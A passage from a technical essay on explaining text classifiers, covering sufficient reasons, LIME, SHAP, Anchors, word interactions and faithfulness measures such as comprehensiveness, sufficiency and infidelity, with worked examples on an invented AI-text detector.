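Sufficient reasons can be very long, but accepting a tiny risk of error can shorten them. In another of the paper's examples, it shortens the explanation from 251 features to one. The classifier has 1,000 features. The first has a weight of 1,000, the rest have a weight of 1 each, and the threshold is 1,250. When all the features are present, the smallest sufficient reason contains 251 of them: the first and any 250 others. But if you fix only the first and toss a coin for each of the rest, about 500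 of the rest will be present, and the total will reach the threshold with a probability above 0.999999.

Subercaseaux and colleagues developed an algorithm to find probabilistic explanations. It ranks the features by how much changing each one would weaken the verdict, then looks for the smallest k for which fixing the top k features preserves the verdict with the required probability, say 0.95. Computing that probability exactly is believed to be intractable when there are many features, so the algorithm estimates it from random inputs.

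Estimates are unreliable when the true probability is almost exactly 0.95. The algorithm therefore picks its target at random from a small range around 0.95, which makes a near tie unlikely. It guarantees, with high probability, that no smaller set reaches the chosen target. The running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, but rises steeply as the range narrows or the allowed risk of failure falls. With 500 features, a range of ±0.1 and a 1 percent risk of failure, each step needs more than 100 million random inputs according to the formula.

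For text, the coin-toss assumption is a bigger problem than the running time. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a document generated by coin tosses would contain about 10,000 different words. Suppose each minor feature in the 1,000-feature example were present in 2 percent of documents, which is more realistic for words. Then only about 20 would usually be present, far short of the 250 needed, and the first feature alone would almost never be enough. Words also differ in frequency, and Subercaseaux and colleagues say their way of choosing features no longer works in that case.

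### When no short set will do

We assume that each of the invented detector's 65 features is either absent or present with the contribution it has in this essay, and that no other feature can appear. For each test, the table shows the smallest set of features that passes for the verdict "human".

| Test | Smallest set |
|---|---|
| Removing the set changes the verdict | 26 small features |
| Keeping only the set, with all other features at zero, preserves the verdict | Empty |
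| Fixing the set keeps the logit below zero whatever the others do | 36 small features |
| Fixing the set preserves the verdict with a probability of at least 0.9 | Empty |

The second test needs no features because the bias alone gives a logit of −1.0. The fourth needs none because setting all 65 features by coin toss gives the verdict "human" about 95 percent of the time. In the worst case for the third, all five strong features are present and every small feature you have not fixed is absent. The bias and the strong features add up to +2.1, and it takes 36 small features to outweigh that.

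An empty explanation is correct, but the student learns from it only that the detector usually outputs "human". A list of 26 or 36 features is informative, but few people will read it, and it still omits the five strong signs of AI. When the evidence is this diffuse, any short explanation that names individual features may be misleading. A designer can describe the small features as a group and also state that no handful of features decided the verdict.

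### Short lists that add up to the right score

A set of features does not show how much each feature matters or whether it raises or lowers the output. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) therefore give each listed feature a weight, and require the explanation to have at most k terms that add up exactly to the model's output. In their example, a model sets a loan's interest rate at 8 percent, and in the two-term explanation the customer's low debt subtracts 3 points and a short credit history adds 11. They point out that keeping only the k largest Shapley values breaks the requirement that the terms add up to the output.

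Many sets of weights can produce the right total, so Koriche and colleagues define a "relevance error". This error is high if the model gives very different outputs for inputs to which the explanation assigns the same total as the input being explained. In that case, the explanation has missed something important. The relevance error is very hard to minimize directly, so they instead minimize the "fidelity error", the average squared gap between the explanation's total and the model's output on random inputs.

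They prove that the relevance error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the fidelity error, where a larger σ keeps the random inputs closer to the original. For six terms (k = 6) and σ = 3, that factor is 1.3. If every input is equally likely (σ = 0), it is 64, so the guarantee is much weaker. In their experiments, the explanations had a lower relevance error than LIME's, which stayed within the length limit but did not reproduce the model's output.

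A correct total has a drawback, though. The result below minimizes the fidelity error for the invented detector with six terms, including the constant, if all inputs are equally likely. The method codes features as +1 when present and −1 when absent, which halves their weights and changes the constant.

| Term | Classifier | Six-term explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.25 | −1.41 |
| Strongest feature for "AI" | +0.45 | +0.29 |
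| Second strongest | +0.35 | +0.19 |
| Three small features | −0.03 each | −0.19 each |
| The other three features for "AI" | +0.75 in total | omitted |
| The other 57 small features | −1.71 in total | omitted |
| **Total** | **−1.50** | **−1.50** |

The explanation reaches the right total by exaggerating three of the small features more than sixfold and understating the two strong ones. This distortion may be acceptable for a neural network, which has no exact list of contributions to show. For a linear classifier, it is better to show a few true contributions and add a line for the sum of the rest.

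### Are the top-ranked features sufficient?

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the features that SHAP ranks highest are enough to produce the classifier's decision. The researchers kept the input's values for the top k features, filled in the rest from other examples in the data, and measured how often the classifier made the original decision. For each k from 1 to 9, they compared SHAP's features with the best set of the same size, which their method, LENS, finds by trying every combination.

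The comparison used credit applications and emails from a spam collection. On both, the best set from LENS was more sufficient than SHAP's at every size, which shows that ranking features by importance does not always give the most sufficient set. But LENS chooses its sets by the same measure that the test uses, so it was almost certain to do at least as well. The spam result is also weak evidence about lists of words, because the features were about ten parts of an email, such as the sender, the subject line and the first sentence. LENS could not have tried every combination of hundreds of words.

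The classifiers in this experiment were nonlinear. With a linear classifier and a single reference document, the best set of k features is the k with the largest contributions towards the verdict, measured from that reference. Ranking features by the absolute size of their contributions could still do worse, because it might include features that count against the verdict.

### Several explanations for one decision

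The classifier labels the film review "positive" with a logit of +0.83. Removing the contribution of any one of positive words (+7.50), length (+2.93) or pronouns (+1.50) would change the label to "negative", so there are three minimal explanations of one feature each. All three are true, but readers who each see only one will form different ideas of the classifier depending on which one they see.

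In practice, a decision often has several minimal sets of words whose removal would change it. For the linear classifier of web pages, Martens and Provost found an average of 25 such sets per page, 12 of them tied for the shortest, even though the search stopped expanding once it had ten. One page would no longer have counted as adult without "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult". Another explanation of the same decision had six words, including "lesbian". Someone checking whether the filter penalizes pages for mentioning lesbians would find a reason for concern only in the second explanation.

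In the invented detector, any 26 of the sixty small features form a minimal removal set, so there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ sets of equal length. A program that prints one of them has to break the tie, perhaps by alphabetical order.

Sufficient reasons have the same problem. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that the number of minimal sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. For example, if a classifier says "yes" when at least 10 of 20 features are present, an input with all 20 has 184,756 minimal sufficient reasons. A simple way to find one is to start with every feature and drop each in turn if the rest are still sufficient, but the result depends on the order you try them in. For linear classifiers, an efficient algorithm can find a smallest sufficient reason, though several may be equally small.

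The length can also depend heavily on the required probability, which is an arbitrary setting. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, for some linear classifiers, raising it slightly makes the shortest explanation many times longer.

One response is to look for the features that all sufficient reasons share. Bassan and colleagues call these features necessary and show that they are exactly the ones that can change the verdict on their own. Necessary features are easy to find for a linear classifier, but a decision may have none. For example, none of the detector's 65 features can overturn its "human" verdict on its own.

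Another option is to show several explanations. Watson and colleagues list the minimal sets that pass their test and report the share of cases with the same verdict that those sets together cover. If the share is low, the reader can tell that the verdict can also be reached in other ways. This works when there are a few alternatives, as with the film review, but 7 × 10¹⁶ sets are too many to list.

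## Can word contributions be trusted when the classifier is not linear?

When a classifier is not linear, word contributions can be trusted only as estimates. A neural network has no fixed weight for the word "good" to multiply by the word's count. Methods such as LIME and SHAP therefore change the text many times, run the classifier on each version, and estimate each word's contribution from the results. This works well if a word has roughly the same effect whatever the other words are, but no single number can describe an effect that depends on them, as that of "good" does when it follows "not".

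### How LIME works

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the standard program does. For a document with 30 distinct words, the steps are:

1. Pick a random number from 1 to 30, pick that many words at random, and delete every occurrence of them.
2. Run the classifier on the shortened text and record the probability of the class in question.
3. Repeat this until there are 5,000 shortened texts.
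4. Give each shortened text a weight, which is larger if more of the words remain.
5. Fit a linear model, the surrogate, that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present. Its coefficients are the word contributions.

The weight in step 4 is

exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²) )

where t is the share of distinct words deleted and ν is a setting called the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. A text that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. So although LIME's explanations are called local, they depend heavily on texts with a third or half of the words missing.

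The bandwidth can determine the sign of a contribution. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" has a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and a reader who sees only the final list of contributions cannot tell that the choice affected them.

Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the document, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate predicts the classifier's output on the shortened texts, and showing the reader the result.

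### Shapley values from random orders

A word's exact Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the words can be added. Twenty words have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so programs usually estimate the average. One method draws perhaps a hundred random orders, adds the words one at a time in each, and averages the change in the classifier's output when the word is added. Kernel SHAP, a widely used alternative, fits a weighted linear model to the classifier's outputs on random subsets of the words, much as LIME does.

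The average does not show how much the effect varies. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2020) illustrates this with a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) trained on data about Titanic passengers. The model predicts a 96 percent chance of survival for a two-year-old boy in second class. If you add his ticket class before his age, class lowers the probability by 7 percentage points and age raises it by 81. If you add his age first, age raises it by 27 points and class raises it by 48. Second class helps a child much more than it helps an adult, so neither feature has one correct effect.

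Gosiewska and Biecek recommend showing the range over the sampled orders as well as the average. In an additive model, the range is zero.

### LIME and Anchors on linear text classifiers

With a linear classifier, you can compare the estimated contributions to the true ones. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that for a linear model on length-normalized TF-IDF values, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately

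1.36 × weight × TF-IDF value

and that the model's weight for one word has almost no effect on the coefficients of the others. The factor is greater than 1 because deleting some words raises the normalized values of the rest. It is a rough constant, but it is the same for every word, so the ranking and the signs are correct.

The proof assumes a very large bandwidth, no limit on the number of words listed, and a document in which no word dominates. It also assumes that the classifier's output is the weighted sum itself, but LIME normally fits probabilities, which are not a weighted sum even in logistic regression. Another proof shows that the coefficients converge with enough samples, but for 30 distinct words at the default bandwidth, its guarantee requires more than 10⁸⁰ samples. Even so, in experiments over 100 runs with the default settings, the coefficients for a linear model closely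 matched the formula.

Anchors, a later method by the inventors of LIME, returns a set of words instead of a number for each word. It looks for the smallest set that keeps the class the same at least 95 percent of the time when each remaining word is replaced by a meaningless token with probability one half. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) proves that an idealized version of Anchors, applied to a linear TF-IDF classifier, adds words that favor the decision in order of weight times inverse document frequency, which is the same order as in FRED.

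The actual program's choice of words is less predictable when the classifier is confident. Suppose a review has ten words that contribute +1 each, and the bias is −1. If you delete each word with probability one half, the review stays positive 98.9 percent of the time. Each word then passes the test on its own, even if its weight is zero, so the program may return any of them.

Lopardo and colleagues measured the effect on three collections of reviews. They compared each anchor with the same number of top words from the predicted order, and calculated the overlap as the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For a logistic regression, the overlap averaged between 0.32 and 0.69. It rose to between 0.59 and 0.82 for reviews that the classifier gave a probability below 0.75.

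In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) used a similar overlap measure to compare both methods with the true contributions of a logistic regression. For each review, they took as many top words as the anchor contained.

| Reviews | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Yelp | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| IMDB | 0.94 | 0.22 |

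LIME's scores are impressive, but the lists were probably very short. On Yelp and IMDB, the scores vary almost exactly as much as they would if every overlap were either 0 or 1, which suggests that most anchors had one word. The test shows that LIME reliably finds the most important word, but not that it ranks the next ten correctly. The low scores for Anchors don't mean that its explanations are wrong, because the method selects sufficient words rather than those with the largest contributions.

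### Benchmarks with known contributions

Two other studies used models whose true feature contributions are known, mostly on tabular data rather than text. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) trained logistic regressions on 20 data sets and took each feature's value times its weight as its true contribution. It compared three methods for explaining the logit, rather than the probability: LIME, kernel SHAP, and permutation importance, which is the average change in the output when you replace a feature's value with values from other cases. The table shows each method's average rank correlation with the sizes of the true contributions, for three ways of rescaling the features before training.

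| Rescaling | LIME | SHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average becomes 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Minimum becomes 0, maximum 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Median becomes 0 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.30 |

These are poor results for such simple models. They also varied widely between data sets. With the first kind of rescaling, SHAP's correlation ranged from −0.30 to 0.90. On Spambase, a collection of emails described mostly by word frequencies, LIME scored 0.61 and SHAP 0.24.

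But much of the disagreement may come from different baselines, because rescaling changes which value counts as zero. After the second kind of rescaling, zero is the lowest value in the data, whereas permutation importance always measures from the average. A method can therefore score badly because it measures something different, as in the comma example.

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues were surprised that permutation importance beat SHAP, and had no explanation. Their formulas suggest that permutation importance should not have done better. For a linear model, replacing a feature's value with values from other cases changes the logit by −w(x − average) on average. This is the linear SHAP value with its sign reversed, and the comparison ignores signs. The gap between 0.55 and 0.40 therefore probably comes from how they ran the methods, such as the reference data they gave SHAP.

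In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) converted the explanations to a common definition before comparing them. They rescaled LIME's coefficients and multiplied them by the feature values, and they added each feature's average contribution back to its SHAP value. If the model combined two features in one term, they compared that term with the sum of the two estimates. They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 if two lists of contributions are proportional and 1 if they are unrelated.

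On six models of housing prices, reoffending and credit risk, SHAP's average error was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. For a neural network that classified images of digits, the errors were 0.05 for SHAP and 0.25 for LIME. On 2,000 artificial formulas, every method got worse as the number of features grew and as the formulas combined more features in one term.

This is good evidence that the method was not the cause of SHAP's poor results in the earlier benchmark. But the comparison favors SHAP, because the averages added to its values come from the true contributions. If a feature's contribution is large and varies little between cases, most of the corrected SHAP value is the added average, which is already close to the true contribution. Comparing sums is also lenient, because it doesn't test how a method divides a joint effect between two features.

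Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether the methods whose contributions best reproduced a model's output were the most faithful. The rank correlation between these two qualities ranged from 0.20 to 1.00, depending on the data and the model. These figures are rough because each is based on at most five methods, but they show that the check Ribeiro and colleagues suggested can reveal a bad explanation, though passing it doesn't guarantee that an explanation is good.

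### What a linear test implies for a neural network

Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues regard such tests as a way to reject methods early, because a method that fails on a simple model is very unlikely to work on a complex one. Methods that pass may still fail on a complex model. This reasoning is sound if the failure on the simple model is real and not a difference in baselines.

LIME's success on linear classifiers transfers poorly to nonlinear ones because linear classifiers are unusually easy to probe. Apart from length normalization, a word's effect on their output hardly depends on which other words LIME deletes. A language model's output may change because the deletions break the text's grammar, and LIME's surrogate model will count that change as an effect of the missing words.

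Lopardo and colleagues ran Anchors on neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, replacing the linear weights with the gradient for each word's value. The overlap between the anchors and the words with the highest gradient times inverse document frequency averaged between 0.45 and 0.76, at least as high as for most of the logistic regressions. These networks therefore behave much like linear classifiers close to a given review. But their input was TF-IDF values, which contain no word order, so the networks could not distinguish "not good, but cheap" from "good, but not cheap".

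All these comparisons date from 2020 to 2023 and used models that are small by current standards. Their rankings of LIME, SHAP and Anchors are best treated as historical results because they depend on the software and settings of the time. The mathematical results and the difficulty with interactions still apply.

### Why one number per word is not enough for "not good"

An interaction occurs when the effect of one word depends on whether another is present. Suppose a classifier reads the two-word review "not good". Each word can be present or absent, so the review has four versions. The second column of the table shows the classifier's logit for each version, and the third shows the predictions of the linear surrogate that best fits those four logits.

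| Words present | Classifier | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | +0.875 |
| "not" | −0.5 | −1.375 |
| "good" | +2.0 | +1.125 |
| Both | −2.0 | −1.125 |

The surrogate has a constant of +0.875 and coefficients of −2.25 for "not" and +0.25 for "good". These three numbers minimize the total squared error, but the surrogate is still wrong by 0.875 on every version.

The Shapley values are also −2.25 for "not" and +0.25 for "good". Adding "good" raises the logit by 2.0 if it comes first and lowers it by 1.5 if it comes after "not", which averages to +0.25. Adding "not" lowers the logit by 0.5 if it comes first and by 4.0 if it comes after "good", which averages to −2.25. The two values add up to the correct logit of −2.0, so the explanation is additively complete.

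The explanation still misrepresents the classifier. A reader who sees "good: +0.25" will expect deleting "good" to lower the logit slightly, but deleting it raises the logit from −2.0 to −0.5. A linear classifier with weights of −2.25 for "not" and +0.25 for "good" gives "not good" the same logit and the same explanation, so a reader can't tell from the explanation which classifier produced it. But deleting "not" raises the logit to +2.0 in the first classifier and only to +0.25 in the linear one.

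Adding a third term for the interaction between the words solves the problem. Gosiewska and Biecek measure the interaction between two features as the joint effect minus the two separate effects, which here is −2.0 − (−0.5) − 2.0 = −3.5. The explanation then gives −0.5 for "not", +2.0 for "good" and −3.5 for the combination. The Shapley values had split the −3.5 equally between the two words.

Including groups of words in an explanation can add too many terms. A document with 100 distinct words has 4,950 pairs, and a phrase like "not very good" requires a group of three words. Gosiewska and Biecek's method therefore calculates the effects of all single features and pairs, ranks them by size, and adds a pair to the explanation only if it ranks above both of its individual features.

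Sets of words don't necessarily reveal interactions either. Lopardo and Garreau built a classifier that labels a review positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, Anchors returned only "good", as it did for a classifier that checks only for "good". LIME also gave some weight to "not" and "bad", but its list couldn't show that they count only when both are present.

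Anchors can also omit one of two interacting words when that word is repeated. Another classifier in the same study requires both "very" and "good". For a review with one "good" and four occurrences of "very", Anchors usually returned both words, but with a fifth "very" it usually returned only "good". If you keep "good" and delete each "very" with a probability of one half, at least one "very" survives 93.8 percent of the time with four occurrences and 96.9 percent with five, which is above the 95 percent threshold Anchors uses. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so repetition doesn't affect its explanation here.

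### How often do interactions matter?

Gosiewska and Biecek looked for interactions in 5,600 explanations, 50 for each of four models on 28 data sets. They report that about 71 percent contained at least one. The counts they print add up to only 36 percent:

| Model | Explanations with an interaction |
|---|---|
| Boosted trees that use one feature each (additive) | 15% |
| Boosted trees with up to two-way interactions | 33% |
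| Boosted trees with up to three-way interactions | 46% |
| Random forest | 51% |

The models in the first row cannot contain interactions, so any interaction the method finds in them is a false alarm. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these false alarms to correlated features. On Spambase, the method found at least four interactions in every explanation of the additive model, but none in at least 47 of the 50 explanations of each of the other three models. The rising percentages in the table suggest that the method detects something real, but none of them reliably estimates how common interactions are.

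They also provide little evidence about text, since the data were tables. How much interactions matter in a text classifier depends on its features. When Dugan and colleagues let a detector of AI-written text combine features, it improved a lot with stylistic rates and very little with SAE features. Single words probably interact more than either, because negation, idioms and sarcasm depend on combinations of words.

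### When does an explanation tell you about the classifier?

The two classifiers with identical explanations for "not good" are a simple example of a general problem. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a person can learn from an explanation beyond what the prediction shows. They start with the set of functions the classifier could be, given what the person already knows, such as all linear functions or all decision trees. The prediction rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if the set that remains is less complex than the set left by the prediction alone. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels (Rademacher complexity).

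The gradient of a linear function is its list of weights, so the gradient and one prediction together determine the whole function. But a gradient is not informative at all when the function could be any differentiable function with bounded output. To prove this, Günther and colleagues take any function that fits a sample of random labels and bend it in a tiny region around the explained point until it has the required gradient there. The function fits the labels as well as before, because its values at the sample points have not changed. The same method works for functions that are linear except for tiny wiggles.

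Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. SHAP values and anchors are not informative about decision trees in general, but they are informative about trees of small depth. They therefore conclude that an explanation of one decision by an arbitrarily complex model gives no tangible information about the model. They doubt that such explanations, in their present form, would be appropriate under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, on the right to an explanation.

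That conclusion is too strong for many text classifiers. The proofs allow for every function in a very large set, including ones that no training procedure would produce, and a developer usually knows more about a classifier than that it is differentiable. In addition, the paper deals with tabular data, and its central result is about the gradient at one point, whereas LIME uses thousands of altered texts. The result also doesn't show that explanations are false, since a Shapley value can be a correct average for one document without showing what the classifier would do with a slightly different one.

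Günther and colleagues suggest two remedies. A developer can guarantee that the classifier is simple or changes smoothly, or can show that the explanation holds for a whole region around the input. The second remedy is often practical for text. A document with 100 distinct words has 166,750 versions with one, two or three words deleted. A developer can run the classifier on all of them and report the largest gap between its output and the output predicted from the listed contributions.

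## How is faithfulness measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by changing the input and checking whether the classifier's score changes as the explanation implies. The two most common measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, always agree when computed on the logit of a linear classifier. For other classifiers, they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. A third measure, infidelity, can disagree with both even for a linear classifier.

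### Removing the named features, or keeping only them

DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness and sufficiency as tests for text classifiers in 2020. Let s(x) be the score that document x gets for its predicted class. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write the two measures as follows:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the named features)

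sufficiency = s(x) − s(the named features alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the score falls when the features are removed, and, despite the name, low sufficiency, meaning that the features alone keep the score up.

With a linear classifier, both measures reduce to familiar quantities. Take the logit as the score, and let "removing" a feature mean setting it to zero. The score is then b + S + R (the bias, the named contributions and the remainder):

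comprehensiveness = (b + S + R) − (b + R) = S

sufficiency = (b + S + R) − (b + S) = R

The two measures add up to S + R, the logit minus the bias, whichever features the explanation names. An explanation that improves on one measure therefore improves by exactly the same amount on the other.

The invented detector's verdict is "human", so positive numbers must now count as evidence for "human", and every sign flips. The bias becomes +1.0, the five strong features contribute −3.1, and the sixty small ones contribute +3.6, for a score of 1.5. The table gives both measures for four possible lists, in logits and in probabilities.

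| Features named | Comprehensiveness, logit | Sufficiency, logit | Comprehensiveness, probability | Sufficiency, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Five largest | −3.1 | 3.6 | −0.17 | 0.71 |
| Five small ones | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| All sixty small ones | 3.6 | −3.1 | 0.71 | −0.17 |

The list of the five largest features scores very poorly, although every number on it is exact, because the features are sorted by absolute size. Sorting them by support for "human" instead would give the best possible score for a list of any length. If a study does not state its sorting rule, readers cannot tell whether a bad score comes from the numbers or the sorting.

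The five small features supply only 0.3 of the 3.6 in favor of the verdict "human", yet their sufficiency score of 0.2 is almost perfect. Even an empty list scores 0.5, because the bias alone already gives that verdict.

One response is to compare each list with an empty input. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use a normalized sufficiency that, for a list that lowers the score, amounts to

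1 − (fall with only the named features) / (fall with no features)

A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than naming no features. The five small features still score 0.63 in probabilities, which is high for a twelfth of the supporting evidence. The denominator is small because the strong features nearly cancel the small ones, so a few small features can close most of the gap.

### Logits, probabilities and averages

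Most studies use probabilities instead of logits. For one document and a linear classifier, this never changes which of two lists is better, because the probability rises whenever the logit does. But comprehensiveness and sufficiency no longer have a constant sum. In the table, they add up to 0.5 in every row when measured in logits, but to between 0.08 and 0.54 when measured in probabilities.

Averages over several documents are more of a problem. Suppose one document has a logit of 6 and another has a logit of 0.5. Removing the features that method A selects lowers these logits by 3 and 0.5, while removing those that method B selects lowers each by 1. Method A has the larger average drop in logits, 1.75 against 1.00. Method B has the larger average drop in probability, 0.12 against 0.08, because lowering a logit from 6 to 3 barely changes a probability that is already close to 1. An average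 in probabilities mostly reflects how well a method explains the close decisions.

Researchers also average over lists of different lengths. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) explains that scores are not comparable across datasets if each dataset has its own cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues therefore removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words and averaged the five results. This average is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

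AOPC = (1/K) × the sum over K cut-offs of [ s(x) − s(x without the features above the cut-off) ]

The corresponding average for sufficiency is calculated by keeping the features above each cut-off instead of removing them. Researchers still average over cut-offs. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) used cut-offs of 10 to 50 percent to test LIME and SHAP on five language models. Their scores can range from −1 to 1, and a negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident without the supposedly important words.

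In a linear classifier, the AOPC for comprehensiveness is a weighted sum of feature contributions. With cut-offs at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, the top tenth of the features count in full, the next tenth count four fifths, and so on, with the bottom half not counted at all. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it doesn't show whether a list of the length actually displayed leads to the right verdict, which is what a designer most needs to know.

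### Infidelity: does the explanation predict the change?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use an explanation only to choose features. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also uses its numbers. It asks how well they predict the effect of a change:

infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

Here I is the list of amounts by which a random change lowers each feature value, and φ is the explanation's list of numbers. The product φ·I, which multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results, is the predicted fall in the score. The bracket is the actual fall, and a perfect result is zero.

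For a linear logit, the actual fall is w·I, where w is the list of weights, so using the weights as φ gives an infidelity of zero for every change. Using the contributions does not, unless the features are all 1 or 0. In the film review, the count of positive words is 3 and its weight is 2.5, so it contributes +7.50. If all three words are removed, the formula correctly predicts a fall of 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 with the weight, but predicts 3 × 7.5 = 22.5 with the contribution. Contributions pass the test only if I records whether a feature was removed, rather than how much it changed.

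Sarpong and Commey give the formula for the φ with the lowest possible infidelity:

φ* = (average of I Iᵀ)⁻¹ × average of I [ s(x) − s(x − I) ]

Here I Iᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in I. For a linear classifier, φ* equals the weights if the inverse exists. The inverse does not exist if the test always removes "Hong" and "Kong" together. Every pair of scores for the two words with the right sum then gives zero infidelity, so the test cannot distinguish between these pairs.

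The choice of changes can determine which list scores better. The table compares the two lists of five features for the invented detector, counting each omitted feature as zero.

| Measure, in logits | Five largest | Five small ones | Better list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | −3.1 | 0.3 | Small |
| Sufficiency | 3.6 | 0.2 | Small |
| Infidelity, removing one random feature | 0.003 | 0.035 | Largest |
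| Infidelity, removing each feature with probability one half | 3.29 | 0.58 | Small |

When you remove one feature at a time, the list of the largest contributions is wrong by at most 0.06, while the other list misses effects as large as 0.9. When you remove about half the features together, the first list makes large errors because the sixty small effects it omits add up. The second list's errors often cancel because the effects it omits total 3.1 in one direction and 3.3 in the other. Every row uses the same classifier, document and contributions.

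### Three explanations, each best on one measure

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders. In their example, the classifier's score is 20 when all four features are present. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. The classifier is not linear, since features 1 and 2 by themselves score only 1, while features 3 and 4 by themselves score 6. The table shows three candidate explanations, each of which names the two features to which it gives the highest numbers. Shanklin and colleagues measure infidelity by removing one feature at a time.

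| Numbers for features 1 to 4 | Features named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation has an infidelity of zero because it gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own. It has the worst sufficiency because feature 1 has a large effect only when other features are present.

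The example is contrived, but its scores behave reasonably. Adding a feature never lowers the score, and dividing all the scores by 20 turns them into probabilities without changing any ranking. The proof shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often they do. In a linear classifier, comprehensiveness and sufficiency always rank two lists of features the same way, because the two measures add up to a constant. Infidelity can still rank the lists the opposite way, as in the invented detector.

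### The choices behind a measure

According to Shanklin and colleagues, anyone who measures faithfulness makes three choices:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- what response from the classifier counts in the explanation's favor
- how to combine the results into one number

They rewrite eight published measures in these terms and sort them into three groups. In the first, which includes infidelity, the explanation's numbers should match the observed changes. In the second, which includes comprehensiveness, disturbing the named features should change the score. In the third, which includes sufficiency, the named features should be enough to support the score.

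They argue that these measures capture different quantities. A list of words can mean "the verdict depends on these" or "these are enough for the verdict", so someone has to choose the meaning before anyone can check whether the explanation is true. Shanklin and colleagues think that the explanation's purpose, the rules that apply to it, and the people it serves should justify that choice.

Shanklin and colleagues use as their case study the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by their Shapley values, calculated relative to an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues see good reason to use a reference applicant who only just qualifies, since the notice should show people where they fell short. The Wells Fargo method allows this, but its published example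 used a strong applicant, at the 75th percentile on every feature.

The setting does not determine how to treat interactions. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named items. An applicant whose credit use had been misreported would have no reason to check it. But if an applicant has two faults and either is enough for a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so a rule based on single corrections would name neither.

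The argument is convincing about why no single measure can serve every purpose. It is less helpful to a developer who has to pick one, because the case study examines only the choice of altered inputs and leaves half of that open. Where the setting is silent, a developer can choose whichever measure makes an explanation look good. The partial remedy is disclosure. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to report their choices together with the reasons for them, and Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use feature contributions. Their survey organizes the methods by five choices:

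- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference input
- the path from the reference to the actual input, for methods that add up gradients along the way
- the random changes used to probe the model
- the quantity to preserve when a method passes credit back through a network's layers

For a linear classifier, the path makes no difference because the gradient is the same everywhere. But the reference matters a lot, as the comma rate showed. A study of top-k lists should also give the unit, the sorting rule and the value of k.

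Reports of correlations also need to specify the set of features they cover. Xie and Al-Moubayed leave out features with no score when they correlate attributions with measured effects. If they had included all 32,768 features of their sparse autoencoder, the result would have mostly reflected agreement about which features to ignore.

### Texts that nobody would write

Some disagreement between measures is measurement error, which better methods can reduce. The best-known source of this error is deleting words. Removing the top words from "the film was surprisingly good" might leave "the was", which is unlike anything in a neural network's training data. If the network's score drops, the cause may be the missing words or the broken sentence.

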